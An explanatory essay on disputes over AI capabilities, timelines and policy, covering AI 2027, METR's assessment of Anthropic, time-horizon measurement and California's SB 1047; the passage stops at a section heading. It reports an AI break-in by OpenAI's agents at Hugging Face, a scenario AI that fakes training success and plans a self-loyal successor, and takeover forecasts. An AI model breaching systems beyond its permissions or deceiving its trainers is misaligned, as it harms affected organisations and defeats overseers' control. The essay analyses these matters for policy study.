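# Disagreement about AI facts and timelines, and whether shared priorities can override it

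## Who disagrees about what, and what counts as agreeing anyway?

AI policy consists of the laws, company commitments and international agreements that govern how people build and use artificial intelligence. The people who shape it disagree about what AI systems can do now, how quickly they will improve and how much harm they could cause. Some expect machines to take over most AI research within a few years, while others expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Both groups have to live under the same rules, so much of the argument is about whether people must settle the factual questions before they can act together.

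Four terms recur in that argument. A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated capability, given as a date or as the probability of reaching it by a date. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, but definitions differ, and a timeline for AGI means little without its author's definition. *Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An *intelligence explosion* is the rapid progress that would follow if AI systems took over the work of improving AI, because better systems would do better research, which would produce still better systems.

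### The parties and their stakes

Frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable of the day, have the most direct stake because a rule can delay their products or expose their trade secrets. They also need governments to tolerate them. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control". At about the same time, the company announced that four outside organisations would assess its systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

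Other technology firms build on the frontier models or compete with them. They worry about rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group in Washington, has warned of such "regulatory moats", as Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports. Governments are responsible for security, growth and public safety, and they compete with one another. Academic researchers supply much of the evidence and need access to the systems they study.

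Safety groups such as METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous behaviour. They care most about catastrophe, and they too depend on developers to grant them access. Other groups, including CDT, work on harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination and surveillance, and fear that talk of catastrophe will draw attention away from them. The public could gain or lose jobs, services and safety, and expresses its views mainly through elections and opinion polls.

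None of these parties is uniform, and people move between them. Miranda Bogen, who runs CDT's AI Governance Lab, co-wrote research on bias in Facebook's advertising, then led responsible-AI strategy at Facebook's parent company, Meta, before returning to advocacy.

### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Much of the debate about speed centres on two publications from April 2025. *AI 2027*, by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, blogger Scott Alexander and colleagues, tells a story with specific dates about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. In early 2026, OpenBrain's systems make its algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would otherwise be. An important step is the "superhuman coder", which co-author Eli Lifland described on the Lawfare podcast as a system as good as the best human programmer but much faster and cheaper.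 By September 2027, the company runs 300,000 copies of a system that outdoes any human at AI research, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Together they speed up progress only about 50-fold, to roughly a year's worth each week, because experiments need computing power and the company has a limited supply.

The system in the story has learned to do well in training without taking on the goals its makers wrote down, and it plans to build a successor loyal to itself. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the race continues and one that is more hopeful.

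In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander says the scenario's intelligence explosion is so fast because it happens inside data centres, before anyone has to build a factory or satisfy a regulator. The authors admit that much of the story is guesswork. By the time they published it, Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028, though 2027 remained his single most likely year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that detail gives people a specific hypothesis to examine but makes the whole scenario less likely to come true.

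Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University set out the rival view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They expect it to take that long because a new method has to pass through four steps: invention, innovation (turning it into products), adoption by users, and diffusion, in which firms, laws and habits change to suit it. Each step has its own limits on how fast it can go. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because every round of learning had to happen on real roads, where mistakes injure people. Factory owners had electric dynamos for nearly 40 years before productivity gains appeared, because they first had to redesign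 their factories.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising. They consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent, and focus less on intelligence than on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue, partly as advice, that people can deny power to a very capable system through audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shut-offs. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an outside comparison of the two publications, points out that the slow path depends on a prediction that there is no quick route to AI that departs from the pattern of past technologies, and on people's choice to keep supervising AI.

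The two camps disagree about what divides them. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, names self-improvement as the key point. It expects AI to enter a loop within two to ten years that ends in systems able to overcome the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor list. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that self-improvement is not the crux for them, because the bottlenecks lie outside the system and a better technical design cannot remove them. They draw their best evidence of slow adoption from hospitals and roads, while the AI Futures Project looks to AI companies, politicians' offices and the military, and argues that the boldest adopters set the pace. Their forecasts remain far apart, though the two groups have since written a joint essay on what they share.

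### Four kinds of dispute

People arguing over AI policy may disagree about present facts, forecasts, values, or the effects of a policy measure, such as a reporting duty, an audit or a pause. Each kind of disagreement needs a different remedy, and people often mix them in one sentence.

One dispute about present facts is how quickly people are adopting AI. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor stress that most of them used it rarely, so it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and they doubt that it has spread faster than the personal computer did. The AI Futures Project team answer that hours of use are a poor measure of importance, and cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. These figures are now old, but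 they show how a dispute about facts can be over what to count, since neither side rejects the 40% figure.

Some disagreements are about forecasts, such as whether an intelligence explosion will come within ten years. Time should settle some of these disagreements, provided the forecasters said clearly enough what they were forecasting. But Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people will be sure, even afterwards, whether someone has built AGI.

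Some disagreements are about what a measure would achieve, such as a ban on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Supporters of a ban argue that governments can monitor a handful of companies more easily than thousands. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the know-how has already spread, that malicious actors will ignore the ban, and that when many products use one model, a flaw in it exposes them all. Two people who agree on timelines could still disagree about the ban.

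Disputes about values concern what matters and who has the right to decide. For example, people can disagree about whether officials should spend their limited attention on discrimination that happens today or on a small chance of catastrophe, and more data about either would not settle the question.

People nevertheless argue about values in technical language, because a phrase like "the risk is too small to justify this law" combines a judgement about how likely a harm is with a judgement about how much it matters. Suppose a law costs *c* and would prevent a harm of size *H* that otherwise has probability *p*. On a simple cost-benefit view, the law is worth having when *pH* is greater than *c*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *c/H*. Someone who counts only people now alive might put *H* at 100 times *c*, and so want the law if *p* is above 1%. Someone who also counts all future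 generations might put *H* at 100,000 times *c*, which lowers the threshold to 0.001%. If both accept that *p* is 0.1%, the first will call the risk negligible and the second will call it grave, and they will sound like two experts with different estimates. Research on *p* would bring them to agree about the law only if it moved the estimate above 1% or below 0.001%.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this sort of calculation for AI catastrophe because there is no record of similar events or precise model from which to estimate *p*. They also argue that it leaves out a value of liberal democracy, that the state should not restrict freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They saw this at work in the 2024 fight over California's AI safety bill. Some opponents were companies protecting their interests, while others were scholars and advocates of progress who, in Narayanan and Kapoor's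 experience, mostly objected that the government was exceeding its authority on unconvincing grounds. This is testimony about motives from people close to one camp, not a survey, but it fits the arithmetic above. Someone who says "the evidence is weak" may be judging the evidence, making a claim about how much evidence the state needs before it may act, or covering for a commercial interest. One way to tell these apart is to ask what finding would change the speaker's conclusion, since if none would, the objection was not about the evidence.

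### Five levels of agreement

Agreement has gradations too. Parties can agree:

1. that a problem exists;
2. that it is a priority, so that they would give something up to deal with it;
3. which measure to take;
4. which numbers to write into the measure;
5. who enforces it.

Agreement decreases further down this list. One example is independent testing of AI models, in which people outside the developer examine its systems.

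Hardly anyone now defends leaving AI developers to check themselves, but the parties have not agreed what outside assessors should look for. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Governor Kathy Hochul launched New York's testing programme, she said the stakes were too high to take companies at their word, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. OpenAI also says that independent assessments can give people a clearer view of how developers manage risk. Yet the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) finds little agreement about what the key risks are or how they might arise.

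Testing has also become a shared priority, which several parties rank highly whatever their reasons. Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bill from a Democrat and a Republican in Congress that would place outside evaluators inside frontier developers, and that Anthropic and Microsoft have suggested similar ideas. CDT notes that the industry's proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights. The choice of what to test determines whose injuries count, even though it looks like a technical matter.

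People also disagree about which measure to choose, because "independent testing" can mean several things. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on some of the bills, describes three state approaches from 2026. Illinois requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. California ordered work on standards for auditors and set up a public register of auditors. Virginia told a legislative commission to study licensing. New York instead gave the work to a state research centre with more than 80 scientists. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own safety plan may never learn what the company's newest model can do.

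Once a rule needs numbers, people disagree about details such as how many days testers get and which documents they can see. The rule has to state which models it covers, often through a compute threshold (an amount of training computation above which the rule applies), how often testers come, how long they stay and what result counts as failure. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site, over three visits, while Apollo Research will have four months inside OpenAI. It adds that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security or intellectual property and will choose which staff Apollo can speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the magazine took those terms from Apollo's announcement. OpenAI promises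 "deep access", including source code and training data. METR had asked for roughly the access an employee would have, and OpenAI acknowledged that it was offering less than METR proposed.

Agreeing on a pass mark is harder still, and here the technical disagreement does get in the way. Center for Democracy and Technology staff report that evaluators struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, adds that the systems change faster than the methods for testing them.

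People agree least about enforcement. California will bar unregistered firms from selling AI audits. New York's centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, and officials must decide how to act on the evidence it supplies. Bogen objects that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour without other tools to back them. It also remains open who will license the auditors, who will pay them and whether a company that fails a test will have to fix anything. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's arrangements for outside evaluators will produce meaningful oversight. These questions have little to do with timelines, because an auditor who depends on the company for fees has the same conflict of interest however soon AGI arrives.

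A shared priority *overrides* a technical disagreement when the parties act together while still disagreeing. A developer who thinks its models are harmless and an evaluator who thinks they are dangerous meet this standard if both accept the same test and abide by its terms. A joint declaration that testing matters does not meet it, because nobody has acted yet. Neither does a law that one side imposes on the other, or a change of mind by one side, which ends the disagreement.

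## How far apart are the technical judgements, and why has evidence not closed the gap?

Forecasts published in 2026 for when AI will be able to do nearly all desk work range from 2027 to about 2050. In November, METR published an unusually close look at how fast one frontier developer is improving its systems. Some forecasters responded by moving their dates forward by a year or more, while others hardly changed theirs.

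### The main forecasts

On 10 November, the AI Futures Project published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which gives one of the earliest forecast dates. It uses two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is, roughly, AI that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than the world's best human researchers with no AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. All the forecasters think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had given SAR only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

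Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because of METR's report. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. They take this to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast (2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.74). Even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. Among the model runs that do reach 1.7, the median date for SAR is February 2027.

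Simpler methods give later dates. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's record of how much of its research it has automated gives late 2027, and extending workers' own estimates of how much more they get done with AI gives mid-2028. These dates are fairly close, but several of the methods use data from the same company, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. The forecasters warn that they wrote quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt any error would overturn the main conclusion.

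The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is a little more cautious in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and says that if there is no slowdown, it would surprise but not shock him if nothing close to it had arrived by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

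In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) conducted in April and May. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

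| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | SAR: AI researchers preferable to the best human team | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | TED-AI: better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 | As for SAR |
| Mowshowitz, in thezvi | November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Later if companies or governments slow development |
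| FRI's experts | April–May 2026 | AGI: better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 | Most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists |
| FRI's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same AGI | Median 2047 | The same |

Differences in definition explain little of this spread. Comparing the dates for SAR and FRI's AGI is misleading, because SAR covers one occupation, AI research, while FRI's AGI covers all desk work. TED-AI is a closer match for FRI's AGI and is more demanding, because it requires AI to beat top experts. Yet Lifland and colleagues think TED-AI could well arrive before 2028, some twenty years before the panel's median.

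People also disagree about how much the definition matters. Those who expect an intelligence explosion think that AI able to do AI research will soon be able to do everything else, so they expect SAR and TED-AI to arrive close together. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the main bottlenecks lie outside the system could expect decades between the two. Companies also use their own definitions. OpenAI says it is making "strong progress" toward an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* SAR must be good enough to replace the human staff, but a system could fit OpenAI's description without meeting that standard.

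The conditions also affect the comparison. FRI's date of 2050 applies only if most of its panel comes to agree that AGI exists this century. If the chance of that is 80%, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%, though combining medians this way is only approximate. The panel was therefore more doubtful than its headline date suggests. It also answered about six months before METR published its findings on Anthropic, and nobody can tell from the June figures how many members would now answer differently.

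### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published those findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the change was due to the company's use of AI in research and development (R&D). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also gave them scores for unreleased models. METR did not ask to try those models itself, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

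The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from the research group Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025 and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one.

METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for that ratio. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and Brinsa explains that choices in the analysis matter more. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty varies across tasks, it got ratios from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

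The ratio also depends on which models are counted. METR gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR: Anthropic's early figures understated its progress, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that including unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He adds that people who see only the released models can still argue that Anthropic made a single jump and then continued at its old speed.

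METR's overall judgement draws on the interviews and internal records as well as the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks (those with a clear goal and a gradable result) about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

METR found it harder to say how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as a cause. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff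 estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, since someone who sets up an experiment 12 times as fast still has to wait for it to run.

New techniques can also speed up progress without AI doing any research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. One year of faster growth at one company is weak evidence of whether the cause was a good run of ideas or a lasting effect of automation.

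METR heard mostly about AI assisting human researchers, and did not find that AI improves itself without people. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although staff described early signs that it soon might. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that finding because it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as Anthropic supplied more information.

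### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR kept the right to disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the material METR saw but could not describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement in methods, as opposed to computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

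Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. If fast progress is dangerous, this is a reasonable argument for keeping the methods secret. Whether the argument covers every redacted forecast and intermediate measure is less clear, and outsiders cannot judge without seeing them.

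Secrecy had already affected what the public learned in August. Anthropic's public risk report that month said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version expressed less certainty, according to Brinsa. It put the central estimate just below two and said that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

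METR itself disclosed two other details in Bot Mutiny that bear on how much weight the assessment deserves. Partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team also received a job offer from Anthropic but declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

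### Tasks inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have published a different kind of evidence, on how often AI agents complete the tasks that people inside the companies give them. The technologist and author Ramez Naam cites this evidence to argue that AI will progress far more slowly than the best-known forecasts predict.

His target is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate. METR times people on a set of tasks, then fits a curve for each model, on which the chance of success falls as human time rises. In the usual form of the curve, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b* log *t*)), with *a* and *b* fitted to that model's results. The 50% horizon is the time at which *a* equals *b* log *t*. The 80% horizon is shorter, because the model succeeds that often only on shorter tasks.

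METR's chart shows the 80% horizon growing from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculates that agents inside the companies succeed 80% of the time on much shorter tasks, of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on capability scores and METR's chart are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. METR had expected a gap of up to tenfold, because an expert often finishes a task much faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times it uses. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

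OpenAI draws a more mixed conclusion from its data. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that estimated success had doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and had risen from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By these figures, OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time on tasks of roughly two hours. This can be consistent with succeeding 80% of the time on tasks of 16 minutes, although the two results sound very different. The 80% figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised, while a researcher who can easily check the result may gain a lot from an agent that fails half the time. The choice of success rate does not explain the gap that Naam found, though, because he uses an 80% success rate on both sides of his comparison.

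The OpenAI data have the advantage of coming from real work, and they show that the agents' success varies widely by task. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. But the task lengths and success rates are OpenAI's own estimates, and people choose which tasks to hand over. If they hand over harder tasks as agents improve, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. Google's chart covers only one period, so it cannot show a trend.

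None of these figures measures how much faster the whole company makes progress, which is what METR tried to estimate at Anthropic. Naam's findings and METR's are therefore compatible. Agents that fail most long tasks could still double the pace of research if people use them for thousands of short ones. Naam's evidence does count against predicting that agents will soon do the whole job, which requires reliability on long and messy tasks. He also doubts how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI, citing the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that greater spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. METR ruled out only faster growth in training computation, so spending on staff or experiments could also have contributed.

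### Why measurement is getting harder

METR has been working on the weakness that Naam criticises. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports METR's latest tests of public models, and its full title warns that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did much worse when the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

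One reason for the difference is reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for success. It works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to use when success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a new direction for research. Testing is harder in these cases too, because a computer can grade thousands of programs overnight, but experts have to read a proposed research plan and may disagree about it. Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests. He said that the results did not surprise him and that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

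Another difficulty with long tasks is measuring how long a person would take. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) points out that METR averages only the successful human attempts, and has to estimate the time when no human succeeded. When the post recalculates the horizons to allow for this, the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time is therefore more certain than the horizons, though an error of that size is far too small to explain Naam's 33-fold gap. The post could not test whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

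Equal steps on the chart may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. It found that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, and that difficulty rises steadily outside that range. A move from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than a move from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes it harder to simply dismiss recent progress, because recent models have had to make the harder move.

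Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which METR lists among the limits of its assessment. The best models already score close to full marks, so further improvement hardly shows. Developers then need harder tests, and for several months nobody knows how the new scores compare with the old ones.

### Why people still disagree

FRI's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents jointly look for the evidence that would change their minds. The 22 participants included domain experts worried about AI and a sceptical group made up mainly of superforecasters. The worried group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved substantially towards the other.

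The participants also looked for the questions that would shift their views the most and be resolved by 2030. FRI expected one of the best of these to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of roughly twenty. The groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the danger would come. The project was small and predates most of the systems that people now argue about, but it remains a rare direct test.

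Four explanations are worth weighing: different starting assumptions, different ideas of what AI is, evidence that only some people can see, and money.

Starting assumptions, which statisticians call priors, can keep people in disagreement even when they agree about what new evidence means. The worried group's estimate of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and the sceptics' 0.12% is odds of about 1 to 830. Suppose something happens that both groups consider ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, each group should multiply its odds by ten, which takes the worried group to 71% and the sceptics to 1.2%. Both have reasoned correctly, but the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 70. To bring the sceptics up to the worried group's original 20%, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not.

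The reactions to METR's November report fit this account. The AI Futures Project already had a model in which faster research speeds up later research, so a higher speed today meant a much earlier date for SAR. Mowshowitz changed his view only a little, because he already believed what the companies had said about their own progress. For someone who thinks that hospitals, laws and factories limit the pace of change, a faster rise in benchmark scores inside one company is little evidence about the economy.

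People's priors depend partly on their basic picture of AI. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The least worried experts knew the least about such ideas. Teaching them might not make them worry, though, because they may not have read about the danger precisely because they already thought it far-fetched.

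*Why They Disagree* (December 2025) used several language models to break down discussions of AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast into claims about definitions, facts, causes and morals. It found that disagreement about existential risk came mainly from different beliefs about causes, in particular whether a complex system's behaviour follows from its design or emerges in ways its designers did not plan. Disagreement about jobs came from different views on whether theories drawn from past technologies still apply. The study found no significant disagreement about moral values in either debate. But podcast guests are not a fair sample of experts, and by Narayanan and Kapoor's account the fight over California's bill was partly about values.

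This second explanation is more fundamental than a difference in priors, because how people think of AI affects what they count as evidence. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, someone who thinks of AI as a tool could blame a poorly secured test, while someone who thinks of it as an agent could see an early case of the behaviour they feared. More details about the break-in would help only if the two views led people to expect different details.

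Private evidence matters more for disputes about the present. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration but changed their minds after seeing the internal data. People who could see only released models had good reason to remain unconvinced. Naam makes little use of Anthropic's data because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and he calls the redactions irresponsible. Outsiders also have reason to be cautious about what a company chooses to summarise. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that its February models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated R&D. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but judged that Anthropic had not supported it. The company's staff survey was too small and imprecise, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no".

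But METR's team still disagreed among themselves after eleven weeks with the data, and Anthropic's own researchers had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Publishing all the evidence would probably narrow the dispute about how fast Anthropic is moving, but do much less to settle what follows from that speed.

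Material interests could bias the estimates, but this is hard to demonstrate. Anthropic was preparing for what could be the largest initial public offering in history when METR published, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Investors may like to hear that a company's progress has doubled, but regulators may respond with new rules, so it is not obvious which way the company would want to skew the estimate. METR takes donations and no payment from developers, but it uses the free access to models that they provide. It also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

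Money cannot be the main reason FRI's participants disagree, because most of the sceptics were generalist forecasters with no product to protect. Money has more influence on what the public gets to see, since McCandlish gives commercial sensitivity as one of his two reasons for the redactions. OpenAI says the law should require AI developers to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. That requirement would make it harder for a company to disclose only what suits it, though lawmakers would first have to decide which figures to ask for.

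## How do technical disputes change the content and timing of rules?

Lawmakers have to write rules while experts still disagree, and the disagreement affects those rules. A call for more evidence can delay a rule, and a disputed number can determine which companies it covers. Lawmakers who cannot agree on how dangerous a system is may give up trying to control it and ask its developer for information instead. Companies and campaigners cite whichever experts support them, and one startling or disappointing model can change minds. All of this happened in California, where state senator Scott Wiener wrote two bills on the same subject. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later.

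### The numbers in SB 1047

The thresholds in SB 1047 would have determined which models the law covered and who was responsible for them. According to the copy of the bill in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the law would have covered a model if its developer used more than 10²⁶ computing operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it and that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Someone else who fine-tuned the model, by training it further on new data, would have become its developer only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million. Below that level, the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care that altered copies did not cause a catastrophe.

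The two tests coincide when a dollar buys 10¹⁸ operations, because $100 million then buys 10²⁶. As computing became cheaper, a model would have needed more operations to fall under the law. At half that price, it would have needed 2 × 10²⁶. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but it could not have lowered the $100 million threshold.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* summarises an early version of the bill that also covered models that used less computation if their developers could reasonably expect similar performance. Legislators had added the $100 million floor by the time an Assembly committee analysed the bill in *SB 1047*, and the final text has no performance test. These changes made the bill easier to apply but less able to cover a small, dangerous model.

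Experts disagree about whether rules should use compute thresholds at all. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, describes three positions. Some researchers favour the thresholds if governments design them well, while others reject them because they consider computation a poor guide to risk. A third group would combine computation with measures closer to the harm, such as test results. The number of people who use a model may be a better indicator of the damage it could do, but nobody knows that number until after release. If a legislature wants developers to take precautions before training, it needs a measure they can know by then, which leaves few alternatives to computation and cost.

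Well-known researchers also took opposite sides on the bill. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported it, and argued in an open letter with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig that its requirements for companies were light compared with the risks. Fei-Fei Li, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng opposed it. Li warned that it would harm open-source development and academic research, while LeCun and Ng wanted the state to regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. The two sides disagreed partly about how soon models would become dangerous, but also about whether a developer should be responsible for what other people do with its model, which better forecasts could not settle.

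### The veto and the year that followed

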